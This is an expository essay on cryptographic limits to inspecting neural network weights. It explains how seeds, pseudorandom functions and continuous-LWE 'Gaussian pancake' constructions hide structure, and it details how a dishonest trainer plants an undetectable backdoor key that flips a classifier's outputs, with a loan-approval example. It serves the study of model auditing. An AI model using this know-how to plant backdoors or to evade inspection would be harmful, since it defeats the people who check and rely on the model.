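# Hidden structure in neural network weights, and simplicity that no efficient test can detect

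## Weights, functions and what it means to look random

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Its weights, a long list of numbers, determine what the function does. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well on a set of examples. There can be billions of weights, and a person learns almost nothing by reading through them. So researchers compress the weights, or measure their size and statistical regularity, and take the result as a sign of how simple the function is or whether the network contains something unusual.

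Results from cryptography limit what such shortcuts can achieve. Cryptographers have proved, under assumptions like those behind modern encryption, that a person can plant structure in the weights of certain networks so that no practical test can distinguish them from weights with nothing planted. The structure may be a backdoor (a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output), a short recipe that generates every weight, or a simple circuit in disguise. The theorems concern stylised networks, and it is harder to establish how much they imply about models trained in the ordinary way. Stating any of them exactly requires a few definitions and a clear distinction between the weights and the function they compute.

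### One function, many lists of weights

A simple example is a two-layer network with a single number x as its input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. Here are two such networks, with each unit's numbers in the order incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight.

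| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −1 |
| Network B | 0.5, −0.5, −2 | 1000, 0, 0.001 |

Both networks compute the same function, which is 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1. B is A with its two units swapped and rescaled. Swapping the units doesn't change the output because the order of a sum doesn't matter. The rescaling multiplies one unit's incoming weight and bias by 1,000 and divides its outgoing weight by 1,000, then does the same to the other unit with a factor of one half. These changes cancel because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. The largest weight in B is a thousand times the largest weight in A, even though the two networks compute the same function.

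A layer with d hidden units has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten units) and d freely chosen scale factors. Reordering the units preserves the network's function under any activation rule, but rescaling them does so only when the rule behaves like the ReLU, which excludes older choices such as the sigmoid. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that for ReLU networks these two operations, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the function for every choice of weights, at least among maps that meet a certain regularity condition. They also showed that each hidden unit that can be rescaled removes one degree of freedom, so a raw count of parameters overstates the richness of the family of functions the network can express.

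Some lists of weights have far more equivalents than that. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 0, its incoming weights can be anything. A network could have a million random digits in those weights and still output 0 on every input.

### Description length

That last network has complicated weights but computes a trivial function, and description length makes the contrast precise. The description length of an object, usually called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of programming language matters little, since switching languages changes the description length by at most a constant that is the same for all objects (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). The objects here are the list of weights, written to some fixed precision, and the function, which can be treated as a complete table of inputs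 and outputs if the inputs come from a finite set.

If a short program prints the weights, adding a fixed routine that runs the network on every input gives a short program for the function. So, for a fixed architecture and input set, the function's description length exceeds that of the weights by at most a constant. The weights' description can be much longer than the function's, as in the network full of unused random digits. The function is therefore simple whenever the weights compress well, but it can be simple or complex when they don't.

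Most strings of bits have no short description, which can be proved by counting. Among all strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2^c has a description of n − c bits or fewer. To prove this, we use the standard convention that programs are self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can tell where a program ends and no program is the beginning of another. We then feed the machine fair coin flips.

1. The machine reads a given program of length L with probability 2^(−L). No program begins another, so these events exclude one another, and over all programs the probabilities add up to at most 1. (This is Kraft's inequality.)
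2. A program of n − c bits or less uses up at least 2^(−(n−c)) of that total, so at most 2^(n−c) such programs exist. The true number is smaller still, because the machine also has longer programs, which use up part of the total.
3. Each program outputs at most one string. Fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2^n strings can therefore have so short a description, and that is a fraction below 2^(−c).

With c = 20, the fraction is less than one in a million. Finzi and colleagues present this bound as a statistical test. Suppose somebody produces a million-bit string and a program that outputs it and is 100 bits shorter. Either the string did not come from fair coin flips, or an event with probability below 2^(−100) has happened. Initial weights usually come from a bell curve instead of from uniform bits, but a similar argument covers them, with −log₂ of the string's probability replacing n.

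However, no algorithm can compute description length. A compression program gives only an upper bound, so a file it fails to shrink may still have a short description. Cryptographers deliberately make such strings with pseudorandom generators, efficient programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random to anyone without the seed. Whether something looks random therefore depends on how much computation the observer can do, and the next definitions take this into account.

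### Tests and their advantage

A test, or distinguisher, is an algorithm that takes a sample, such as a list of weights, and outputs 1 or 0. It may use randomness, and it is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the sample. Its advantage on two distributions P and Q is the absolute difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on a sample from P and the probability that it outputs 1 on a sample from Q.

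For a small example, let an honest weight take the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and let a suspect weight take them with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. A test that outputs 1 on positive weights does so 25% of the time for honest weights and 30% of the time for suspect ones, so its advantage is 0.05. A test that outputs 1 when the weight is 0 has an advantage of 0.10, and no test on a single weight does better. Wichs and Kiffer, in lecture notes on cryptography, equate the largest advantage any test can reach with the total variation distance between the distributions. Here that distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10. If a coin flip decides which distribution the weight comes from, the best test identifies the source correctly 55% of the time.

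A difference that gives a test an advantage of only 0.10 on one weight is almost certain to be detected across many independent weights. Among 1,000 such weights, an honest list contains about 500 zeros and a suspect list about 400, and each count typically varies by about 16 either way. A test that counts the zeros and sets the cut-off at 450 has an advantage above 0.99. The rest of the discussion therefore uses distributions over entire lists of weights.

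Two distributions are statistically close when their total variation distance is small. No test can then tell them apart well, however long it runs. They are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if, as a size parameter n grows, it eventually becomes smaller than one over any polynomial in n. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n³ is not. Strictly speaking, computational indistinguishability is a property of two families of distributions, with one pair for each n, so it gives no numerical bound for a single network of fixed size.

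Two distributions can be computationally indistinguishable yet statistically far apart. The standard example is the output of a pseudorandom generator compared with truly random bits, because a tester with unlimited time could try every seed. Statistical closeness guarantees computational indistinguishability if the distance is negligible, but distributions are often called close when the distance is larger than that. The backdoor that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) built in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* moves the distribution of weights by a distance of roughly √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs and m the number of units in the first layer. With ten thousand inputs per unit, this is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The distance caps the advantage of every algorithm, efficient or not, but an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about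 that order, which is not negligible by cryptographic standards.

### What makes a backdoor undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses these notions to define what it means to hide a backdoor. Its running example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could return a classifier that works well on ordinary applications but also contains a mechanism known only to the company. It could then sell customers a way to get their loans approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the amount they request.

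The definition of an undetectable backdoor uses three procedures. *Train*, which inserts no backdoor, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier with outputs +1 and −1. *Backdoor* takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key. *Activate* takes an input x and the key and returns an altered input x′ within a fixed small distance of x. The backdoored classifier gives opposite answers on x and x′. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if the classifiers returned by Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those returned by Train.

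This requirement constrains a backdoor even if nobody inspects the weights. Measuring accuracy on fresh examples is an efficient test, so if Backdoor produced noticeably worse classifiers than Train, the bank could tell them apart. An undetectable backdoor therefore has to leave ordinary accuracy intact, and altered inputs have to be very rare among natural ones. The requirement also compares two procedures, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular list of weights is undetectably backdoored until somebody has specified the honest procedure it might have come from.

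What a tester can detect depends heavily on how much of the model they can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A white-box tester receives the complete description of the model, including every weight, and can also run it, so any backdoor that escapes white-box testing also escapes black-box testing. In much of the security literature, these terms describe the attacker's access, but Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the access of the person trying to detect the backdoor. They also define a weaker version of undetectability, in which the tester learns only averages, such as the model's expected error.

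Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* connects the two main versions to two reasons for buying a model from outside. A company with no expertise in machine learning hands over its data and tries out the model it gets back, which is black-box testing. A company that knows which network and training method it wants, and lacks only the computers, can inspect every weight in the result. The first company is much easier to fool. One of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a checker for secret signatures to an existing classifier. No efficient querying will reveal the checker, but someone who inspects the network may well notice the extra part.

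### Three questions to ask of each result

Phrases such as "undetectable" and "looks random" leave out most of what a theorem establishes, including what the construction hides. It may hide a key that changes the model's outputs or a short program that generates the weights, and a network can contain either without the other. A short description may also specify the weights themselves or only the function they compute.

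Whether structure is hidden also depends on who is testing for it. A tester may only be able to query the network or may see all its weights (white-box access), and may be limited to efficient computation or have unlimited time. Bogdanov and colleagues obtain a guarantee that holds even against white-box testers with unlimited time. Such a tester can use exhaustive search to recover a vector that works as the key, but still can't tell whether anyone planted it, because honest weights nearly always admit such vectors too.

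Every claim that suspect weights are undetectable compares them with a reference distribution, the distribution of honest weights. If that distribution is unusual, the theorem can be much easier to prove but less informative. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this objection to a 2024 construction that uses obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs while preserving what they compute. The construction hides a backdoor from white-box testers, but the honest models in the comparison must also contain scrambled circuits. A tester who expected the output of ordinary training would find both the honest and the backdoored models strange.

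## Short descriptions that no efficient test can find

### A million weights from a 256-bit seed

For example, a network might have 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, with each weight stored as a 16-bit number. The first layer then has one million weights, or 16 million bits. To fill it, the builder flips 256 coins, uses the results to seed a pseudorandom generator and cuts the generator's output into 16-bit weights. Training then adjusts only the 1,000 output weights.

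The first layer has a very short description: the seed, the generator's code and an instruction to cut up the output. If the code takes 20,000 bits, the description is 20,256 bits long, about 0.13% of the layer's size. The output weights add another 16,000 bits, so the network's function also has a short description.

Someone who has the weights but not the seed can compress them only by breaking the generator. The proof, a reduction, turns a good compressor into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin flips.

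1. Suppose an efficient, lossless compressor saves at least 20 bits on a fraction p of the layers that the generator produces.
2. On 16 million coin flips, the same compressor saves 20 bits less than once in a million tries. Lossless compression must give different strings different compressed forms, so the counting argument for short programs applies to compressed files as well.
3. The test runs the compressor on its sample and outputs 1 if the result is at least 20 bits shorter. Its advantage is at least p minus one in a million.
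4. An efficient test has only a negligible advantage against a secure generator, so p can't be much more than one in a million.

For a saving of c bits, the bound is 2^(−c). The guarantee is asymptotic, but the reduction also matters in practice at 256 bits, where a program that saved 20 bits on even 1% of such layers would be an attack on the generator. The test never decompresses the files, so the argument applies even to files that would take centuries to unpack. It also applies to compressors written by people who know the generator's code, because only the seed is secret.

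The trained output layer doesn't help a tester either. Someone with 16 million bits of unknown origin could train an output layer on top of them and examine the finished network. If that revealed whether the bits came from coin flips or from the generator, the procedure would be an efficient test that breaks the generator. The same reasoning applies if the builder converts the uniform bits into weights that follow a bell curve, because the conversion is also efficient. Only a tester with unlimited time could do better, by trying all 2^256 seeds.

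The comparison with coin flips is somewhat artificial, since ordinary software rarely flips coins. JAX, Google's numerical library, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the encryption key, as Finzi and colleagues point out. An honest first layer made this way has a short description as well. A tester who somehow recovered the seed would learn how the weights came about, but would have no evidence that anyone had tampered with them. (Some software generators fall short of cryptographic standards, and an efficient program that knows such a generator may be able to compress its output.)

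### One-way functions and exact description length

The argument needs a secure pseudorandom generator, and such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but their existence is equivalent to the difficulty of a problem about description length.

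The problem uses a time-bounded version of description length, K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Unlike unlimited description length, K^t is computable, because one can run every program of up to roughly n bits for t(n) steps and note the shortest that prints x, but this takes exponential time. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n, with constant ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. This means that for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm fails to compute K^t on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

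One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of K^t. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, because a program can contain the string and print it. Liu and Pass define a function f that takes two inputs, a number ℓ from 1 to n + c and a string of n + c bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then returns ℓ and the program's output.

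Anyone who could invert f could compute K^t(z) by trying to invert f on the pairs (1, z), (2, z) and so on. The first ℓ that works is the length of the shortest program. This method works for most strings z even if the inverter occasionally fails, because f produces the relevant pairs often enough. If K^t(z) = w, a random input to f produces the pair (w, z) with probability at least 2^(−w)/(n + c). Since w is at most n + c, this is smaller than 2^(−n), the probability of z under coin flips, by a factor of at most 2^c(n + c), which grows only in proportion to n. An inverter that failed on a sizeable fraction of strings z would therefore fail noticeably often on random inputs to f. So if K^t is mildly hard, every efficient inverter of f fails at least occasionally, and a standard amplification theorem by Andrew Yao turns f into a fully one-way function.

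The other half builds a generator from a one-way function. The generator's outputs have a small K^t, while random strings almost always have a K^t close to n, so an algorithm that computed K^t correctly on every string could tell the two apart. But proving mild hardness also requires ruling out algorithms that make rare mistakes. An ordinary generator's outputs are so rare among all strings that such an algorithm could be wrong about every one of them. Liu and Pass constructed a generator whose output is only about log n bits longer than its seed and which, at least on a suitable subset of seeds, loses only about log n bits of entropy. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with few errors overall must be right about many of them, and so can distinguish them from random strings.

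The theorem is only about computing K^t exactly on uniformly random strings, nearly all of which have no short description. For such strings, always answering n gets very close to K^t. At n = 16 million, this answer is within about 24 bits of the true value, plus an additive constant, for all but roughly one string in 16 million. Liu and Pass showed that the equivalence also holds for approximations with an error of d·log n bits, for any constant d, but the hard part is still doing slightly better than always answering n.

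Layers generated from a seed make up at most 2^256 of the 2^16,000,000 possible layers. An algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still compute K^t correctly on practically all strings. The seed in the example is therefore hidden by the security of the generator, not by the theorem about K^t. The theorem also doesn't imply that simple strings are hidden in general, since any file compressor will shorten a string of 16 million zeros. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) adds a further restriction by separating computing K^t from certifying that a string is random in the unlimited sense.

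### What it costs to compress almost optimally

Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if there is a distribution that an efficient program can sample but no efficient compressor can reliably compress to near the shortest length. On more than 1% of samples, any given efficient compressor fails to produce a program within c·log² n bits of the shortest, for some constant c and all large enough n. Both the shortest program and the compressor's output may take any amount of time to run.

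To get hard samples from a one-way function, a sampler can flip a fair coin and output n truly random bits on heads, or n bits from a generator on tails. The generator's seed has at most n^(1/3) bits. For n = 16 million, that limit is 252 bits, almost the seed length in the example. A compressor that came close to optimal on 99% of this mixture would have to do well on many samples of both kinds. Zimand turns such a compressor into a test that accepts a string if its apparent description length is at most √n. The test would accept at least 57% of generated strings but only about 45% of random ones, which contradicts the security of the generator.

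Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, then for infinitely many lengths n, an efficient algorithm can estimate the probability of a typical sample from any distribution that is efficient to sample. The logarithm of one over that probability is close to the sample's shortest description length. Bauwens and Zimand had already shown how to compress a string efficiently to nearly its shortest length, given a good estimate of that length. So a general method for compressing typical data almost optimally would be incompatible with most of modern cryptography.

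Whether an efficient compressor can shorten a string may also depend on the order in which it reads the bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) considers a string that consists of a generator's output followed by the seed that produced it. An efficient program can compress the string by keeping only the seed and regenerating the rest. But no efficient algorithm can predict each bit of the output from the bits before it, so an efficient compressor that reads from left to right can't shorten the long first part. The equivalent for a network would be a weight file with the seed stored at the end.

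*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a case in which the choice of search method matters even more. The target sequence encodes a hidden binary number of k digits, and each digit corresponds to one unknown setting in a short program. Any program with a wrong setting scores zero, so the scores don't show how close a program is to the right one. A search that uses only scores needs about 2^(k−1) attempts on average, or 550 billion for k = 40. Reading the first term of the sequence instead reveals the number after a few arithmetic steps, so the structure is hidden only from trial-and-error search. Silva also proved that if one-way functions exist, then for every polynomial-time method there is a family of targets that each have a short and fast program, and the method fails to find such a program for almost all of them.

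Search can still find many short programs. For 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, Silva's search system found a program that compressed the data and correctly predicted further terms. The sequences came from an encyclopedia of integer sequences and from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed local rule. One success was Rule 30, a cellular automaton with chaotic behaviour. A program of 74.5 bits prints the first 500 cells of its central column. Looking random to the eye, or being incompressible by a standard file compressor, is a much weaker property than cryptographic pseudorandomness.

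All the guarantees so far concern samples from a distribution. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for individual infinite sequences. It compares two measures of how much information a sequence carries per bit. The first is the rate at which K^t grows along the sequence, for the best polynomial time limit. The second is based on efficient gamblers who bet on each bit in turn, and it measures how unfavourable the game can become before no such gambler can win without limit. With no time limit, the two measures agree on every sequence. With a polynomial time limit, if one-way functions exist, the first can be near 0 while the second is close to 1, which is almost the largest possible gap.

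### Simple functions with random-looking tables

In the seed example, the list of weights is long but has a short description. The table of a function's outputs can have the same property. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each key, that are all easy to compute. If someone picks a random key and lets a tester query the resulting function on any inputs, no efficient tester can distinguish it from a function whose outputs were all set by coin flips.

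A classic construction builds such a function from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. To evaluate the function on the input 101, we first run the generator on the key. The first digit is 1, so we keep the right half of the output and run the generator on that. The second digit is 0, so we keep the left half of the new output and run the generator again. The third digit is 1, so we keep the right half, and its first bit is the function's value. An input of n digits takes n runs, but the table of the function's values has 2^n entries. For 40-digit inputs, the table holds about 1.1 trillion bits, all determined by the key and a short program.

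A neural network can compute such a function. Goldberg and colleagues describe circuits of threshold gates as a discrete analogue of neural networks. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a cut-off. Such gates can imitate the AND, OR and NOT gates of a digital circuit, so a network of moderate size with enough layers can compute any function that has a small circuit. The circuit is in effect a compressed version of the table, and one can compute any entry without unpacking the rest.

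Whether a tester can detect the simplicity depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester sees only a sample of the table and can't tell that the table has a short description. A white-box tester already has a short description, the network itself, and may be able to read the key from the weights. A pseudorandom function by itself therefore hides its simplicity only from testers who see only outputs, and hiding it from someone who has the weights requires another tool, such as obfuscation. In the seed example, however, the weights look random even to a white-box tester.

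A tester might also have the entire table. Reading it takes at least 2^n steps, and a test that is efficient relative to the table's size may take time polynomial in 2^n. If the key has only n bits, this is enough time to try every key. The function can still look random if the key is longer and the generator resists attacks that run for 2^(k^δ) steps on a k-bit key, for some constant δ > 0.

This stronger assumption rules out any complexity measure that can be computed efficiently from the complete table of a function, gives a low score to every function with a small circuit, and gives a high score to at least half of all functions. Razborov and Rudich called a test of this kind a natural property in the 1990s, and Goldberg and colleagues review its role in complexity theory. Such a measure would break a pseudorandom function by distinguishing it from a random one, because it would give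 the pseudorandom function a low score for having a small circuit and give a random function a high score at least half the time. The argument does not apply to a measure that is slow to compute, fails to give some simple functions a low score, or covers only a class of functions too restricted to include pseudorandom ones.

### Structure relative to an observer

Perhaps a useful notion of structure should exclude short descriptions that no efficient observer can find. Finzi and colleagues take this approach, dividing the information in data into structure, which they call epiplexity, and unpredictable content, which they call time-bounded entropy. Both depend on the computing time limit, T.

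The definition starts with a random variable X whose values are n-bit strings. A model is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps: draw a sample, and compute the probability P(x) of any given string x. The best model P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is in hand. Finzi and colleagues then define

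- epiplexity as S_T(X) = |P*|, and
- time-bounded entropy as H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

The table compares these with two older measures for three kinds of n-bit data. Here c is a constant, k is the length of the seed, and ε is the largest advantage that an efficient test can have against the generator. The last column describes a string that is 0101… or 1010… with equal probability.

| | Coin flips | Generator output | Alternating string |
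|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | n | k | 1 |
| Time-bounded description length | almost always about n | at most k + c | constant |
| Time-bounded entropy | between n and n + c | between n − 2 − nε and n + c | constant |
| Epiplexity | constant | at most c + nε | constant |

The two newer measures have nearly the same values for generated data as for coin flips, while the two older ones reflect the short seed. The proof resembles the reduction for compressors. If a model gives a string a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)), it saves at least t bits on that string. The probabilities add up to 1, so a model can save that much on at most a fraction 2^(−t) of all strings. Checking whether the model saves t bits is an efficient test, so the fraction among generated strings is at most 2^(−t) + ε. Adding these bounds for t = 1, 2, …, n shows that the average saving is at most about 1 + nε bits,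 so nearly all n bits remain unpredictable. A model that gives every string the same probability has a total description length of n + c bits, so the best model's total is at most n + c. Since the data takes up nearly n of those bits, almost nothing is left for the length of the model itself, which is the epiplexity.

For the first layer in the seed example, n is 16 million. If no permitted test has an advantage above 2^(−64), nε is less than a trillionth of a bit. The layer then has a time-bounded entropy of about 16 million bits and almost no epiplexity, although its seed has only 256 bits.

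This result is sensible for Finzi and colleagues' question, which is what data are worth training on, because a learner with limited time gains nothing from the output of a secure generator. But for someone who wants to know whether a particular layer has a short description, calling the layer random mostly restates the problem. The result follows from the generator's security, which already implied that efficient tests can't distinguish the layer from coin flips. The scores for the two cases agree because the definition leaves out whether the layer has a short description.

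The scores also depend on treating the layer as one draw from a distribution, because epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are defined for a random variable. In the table, the seed varies. If the random variable is instead one fixed layer, a model can store that layer's seed and assign the layer probability 1. The two measures then add up to at most about 256 bits plus the length of the program, so the same 16 million bits count as almost entirely predictable instead of almost entirely random.

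Finzi and colleagues describe epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract, but their definition limits only the time needed to run a model, not the time needed to find it. One of their proofs gives an example. The data consist of m random bits, x, followed by the output of a pseudorandom function on x, which is more than 4m bits long. The function's m-bit key stays fixed. The total description length, counting both the model and the data, is about 2m bits for a model that stores the key and more than 5m for a model that treats everything as random. The model with the key also runs within the time limit, so the definition favors it, even though no efficient learner could recover a randomly chosen key from the data.

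Finzi and colleagues estimate entropy and epiplexity by training neural networks, so their estimates can treat data as random when the definition does not. In one experiment, the networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of Rule 30, given the starting row. Training made no progress, so the estimate was maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Yet a short program can carry out those steps with about 3,000 cell updates. Under the definition, with even a modest time limit, the final row therefore contains almost no unpredictable information once the first row is given. Finzi and colleagues mention that the definition could be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach. That would bring it closer to the measurements, but whether data counted as random would then depend on the training procedure.

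## Secret directions planted in random weights

A builder can hide something in random weights without generating them all from a seed, by drawing them almost honestly but making them slightly irregular along one secret direction. Goldwasser and colleagues used this idea for two backdoors, one in a network of cosine units and one in a ReLU network. In both cases, the honest weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the tester can see every weight but can only run efficient tests.

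### A key that flips every feature

The cosine network uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It has one hidden layer. For an input x made of d numbers, hidden unit i computes cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)). Here ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The d entries of g_i are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and b_i is a uniform draw between 0 and 1. Training leaves these numbers as they are and adjusts only the output weights w_i. With m hidden units, the classifier is

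sgn(Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))),

where the sum runs over all m units and sgn returns +1 or −1.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s, the backdoor key, and draws each g_i so that ⟨g_i, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 7.5 or −2.5. The rest of the training follows the honest procedure. To change the classifier's answer on x, the trainer adds s to x. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i is 3.10 and ⟨g_i, s⟩ is 7.49, the unit's value changes from 0.81 to −0.84. Since all the units change sign together, the weighted sum does too, whatever output weights the training produced.

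The flip is not exact, because the inner products are only close to half-integers. If each is within ε of a half-integer and the vector of output weights has length 1, the new weighted sum differs from the negative of the original by at most 2πε√m. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training keeps the sum at least 1/m^a away from zero on every valid input, for some constant a. The trainer can then make ε small enough for the sign to flip. If this assumption is false, the sign may not flip for an input very close to the decision boundary.

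The key can be sparse, with most of its entries zero. For any constant c, it can have about d^(1/c) nonzero entries and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)), where d is the number of inputs. With a million inputs and c = 3, the key changes 100 inputs by about 2 each and has a length of 20.

Planting the backdoor differs from honest training only in how the random numbers are drawn. A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data, but the model could still contain the backdoor unless the proof also covered the source of the random numbers.

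### Spikes in one direction and a bell curve in the others

The trainer gets suitable vectors g_i from a problem introduced in *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020). It is a variant of learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography. LWE asks for the solution of a system of linear equations modulo a whole number q when every equation contains a small error. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly.

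The continuous version replaces whole numbers with real ones. A sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector with n entries and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here u is a secret vector of length 1, γ is a fixed scale, e is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

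We then keep only the samples in which z is close to ½ and discard z. For each remaining vector y, γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a half-integer. These vectors can serve as the g_i, and the key is s = γu. Bruna and colleagues analysed the version with z close to 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues used ½ instead because they needed the cosines to change sign.

Along the secret direction, the value t = ⟨y, u⟩ has a density proportional to

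e^(−t²/2) · Σ_k exp(−(k + ½ − γt)²/(2β²)),

where k runs over all whole numbers. This is a bell curve cut into narrow spikes. With γ = 20 and β = 0.01, there is a spike every 0.05, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. In space, the vectors lie on thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. In the directions perpendicular to u, the distribution is exactly Gaussian.

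Looking along a direction at an angle φ to u mixes t with an independent Gaussian variable, which blurs the spikes. The main ripple in the density shrinks by a factor of exp(2π²γ² sin²φ). For γ = 20, this factor is about 11 at one degree and 10^26 at five degrees. In 100 dimensions, more than 90% of directions are within ten degrees of perpendicular to u, so a tester who looks along random directions will see only bell curves. Single weights look Gaussian for the same reason, since each is the component along a coordinate axis.

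The planted layer also has a slightly shorter description than one with nothing planted in it. Someone who knows the key can predict the fractional part of ⟨g_i, s⟩, which saves about 4.6 bits per hidden unit when β = 0.01. With a million units, that is 4.6 million bits, far more than the few thousand needed to write down the key. But a million units with a million 16-bit weights each take up 16 trillion bits, so the layer remains almost incompressible even for the trainer, unlike the layer in the seed example, which was nearly all redundant.

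### Why eigenvalues and averages miss the direction

A spectral test computes the covariance matrix of the vectors g_i and checks for unusual eigenvalues, which are the variances along the matrix's main directions. The test fails here because the spikes are so close together that dividing the bell curve into spikes hardly changes its variance. For γ = 20, the variance along u differs from 1 by less than 10^(−3,400), while an estimate from a million vectors has an error of about one part in a thousand.

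With enough vectors, the covariance would reveal u. Bruna and colleagues showed that the number needed grows exponentially with γ². If γ were only about √log n, the test would be efficient, so the trainer has to choose a larger γ.

Other statistical methods do no better. A statistical-query algorithm chooses functions one at a time, and receives each function's average over the distribution, to within a permitted error, before choosing the next. It never examines individual samples. Means, variances and higher moments can all be estimated this way. Bruna and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that when γ is of order √n such algorithms need exponentially many queries in n, even if the permitted error is exponentially small. The ripple is visible only in directions very close to u, and n-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are far apart,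 so one average can rule out only a tiny fraction of them.

This bound does not cover algorithms that exploit exact relations between individual samples, and one of these, the LLL algorithm, solves the problem when there is no noise. LLL is a standard method for finding fairly short vectors in lattices, and it can find integers c_i for which Σ c_i y_i is extremely short. The inner product of that sum with γu is then far below 1, so the matching combination of the z_i gives an ordinary linear equation for u instead of one modulo 1. Solving n such equations gives u. With noise, the c_i also multiply the errors, and the c_i are so large that the errors swamp the equation. The trainer must therefore make the inner products close enough to half-integers for the key to work, but not so close that the remaining errors are exponentially small.

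### From a test on networks to short lattice vectors

Cleverer tests might still exist, but a chain of reductions from two lattice problems is evidence against them. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot efficiently estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice to within a polynomial factor, or find n short, linearly independent vectors in it. The reductions would turn an efficient test for the backdoor into an efficient algorithm for both problems, so the backdoor is undetectable if at least one of them is hard.

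1. Suppose an efficient test distinguishes backdoored cosine networks from honest ones. As with the seeded layer, anyone can train output weights on top of vectors of unknown origin and run the test, so it also distinguishes planted vectors from Gaussian ones.
2. It then solves the continuous LWE problem. The solver takes samples with n entries, keeps those with z close to ½, scatters their entries over n randomly chosen positions out of d, and fills the other positions with fresh Gaussian numbers. The result has exactly the distribution of the sparse planted vectors, or is purely Gaussian if the original samples were.
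3. A solver for continuous LWE can find the lattice point nearest to a given point. Let L be a lattice, and let L* be its dual, the set of vectors whose inner product with every vector in L is a whole number. Take a point p + r, where p belongs to L* and r is a short unknown offset. For any y in L, ⟨y, p + r⟩ and ⟨y, r⟩ have the same fractional part. If we add Gaussian noise to blur the lattice's regular grid, y and this fractional part form a continuous LWE sample whose secret direction is that of r. A solver that only answers yes or no can guide a random walk towards r, and subtracting r gives p.
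4. A quantum algorithm that Oded Regev published in 2005 uses the ability to find nearby points of L* to produce shorter random vectors in L. Repeating steps 3 and 4 yields ever shorter vectors, until they solve the original lattice problem to within a factor of about n/β.

In each round the quantum step makes the vectors longer by a factor of about √n and the solver has to more than compensate, which is why the proof requires γ ≥ 2√n. (Bruna and colleagues use Gaussians with variance 1/(2π). With variance 1, the requirement is about 0.8√n, so the key of length 20 on 100 inputs meets it.)

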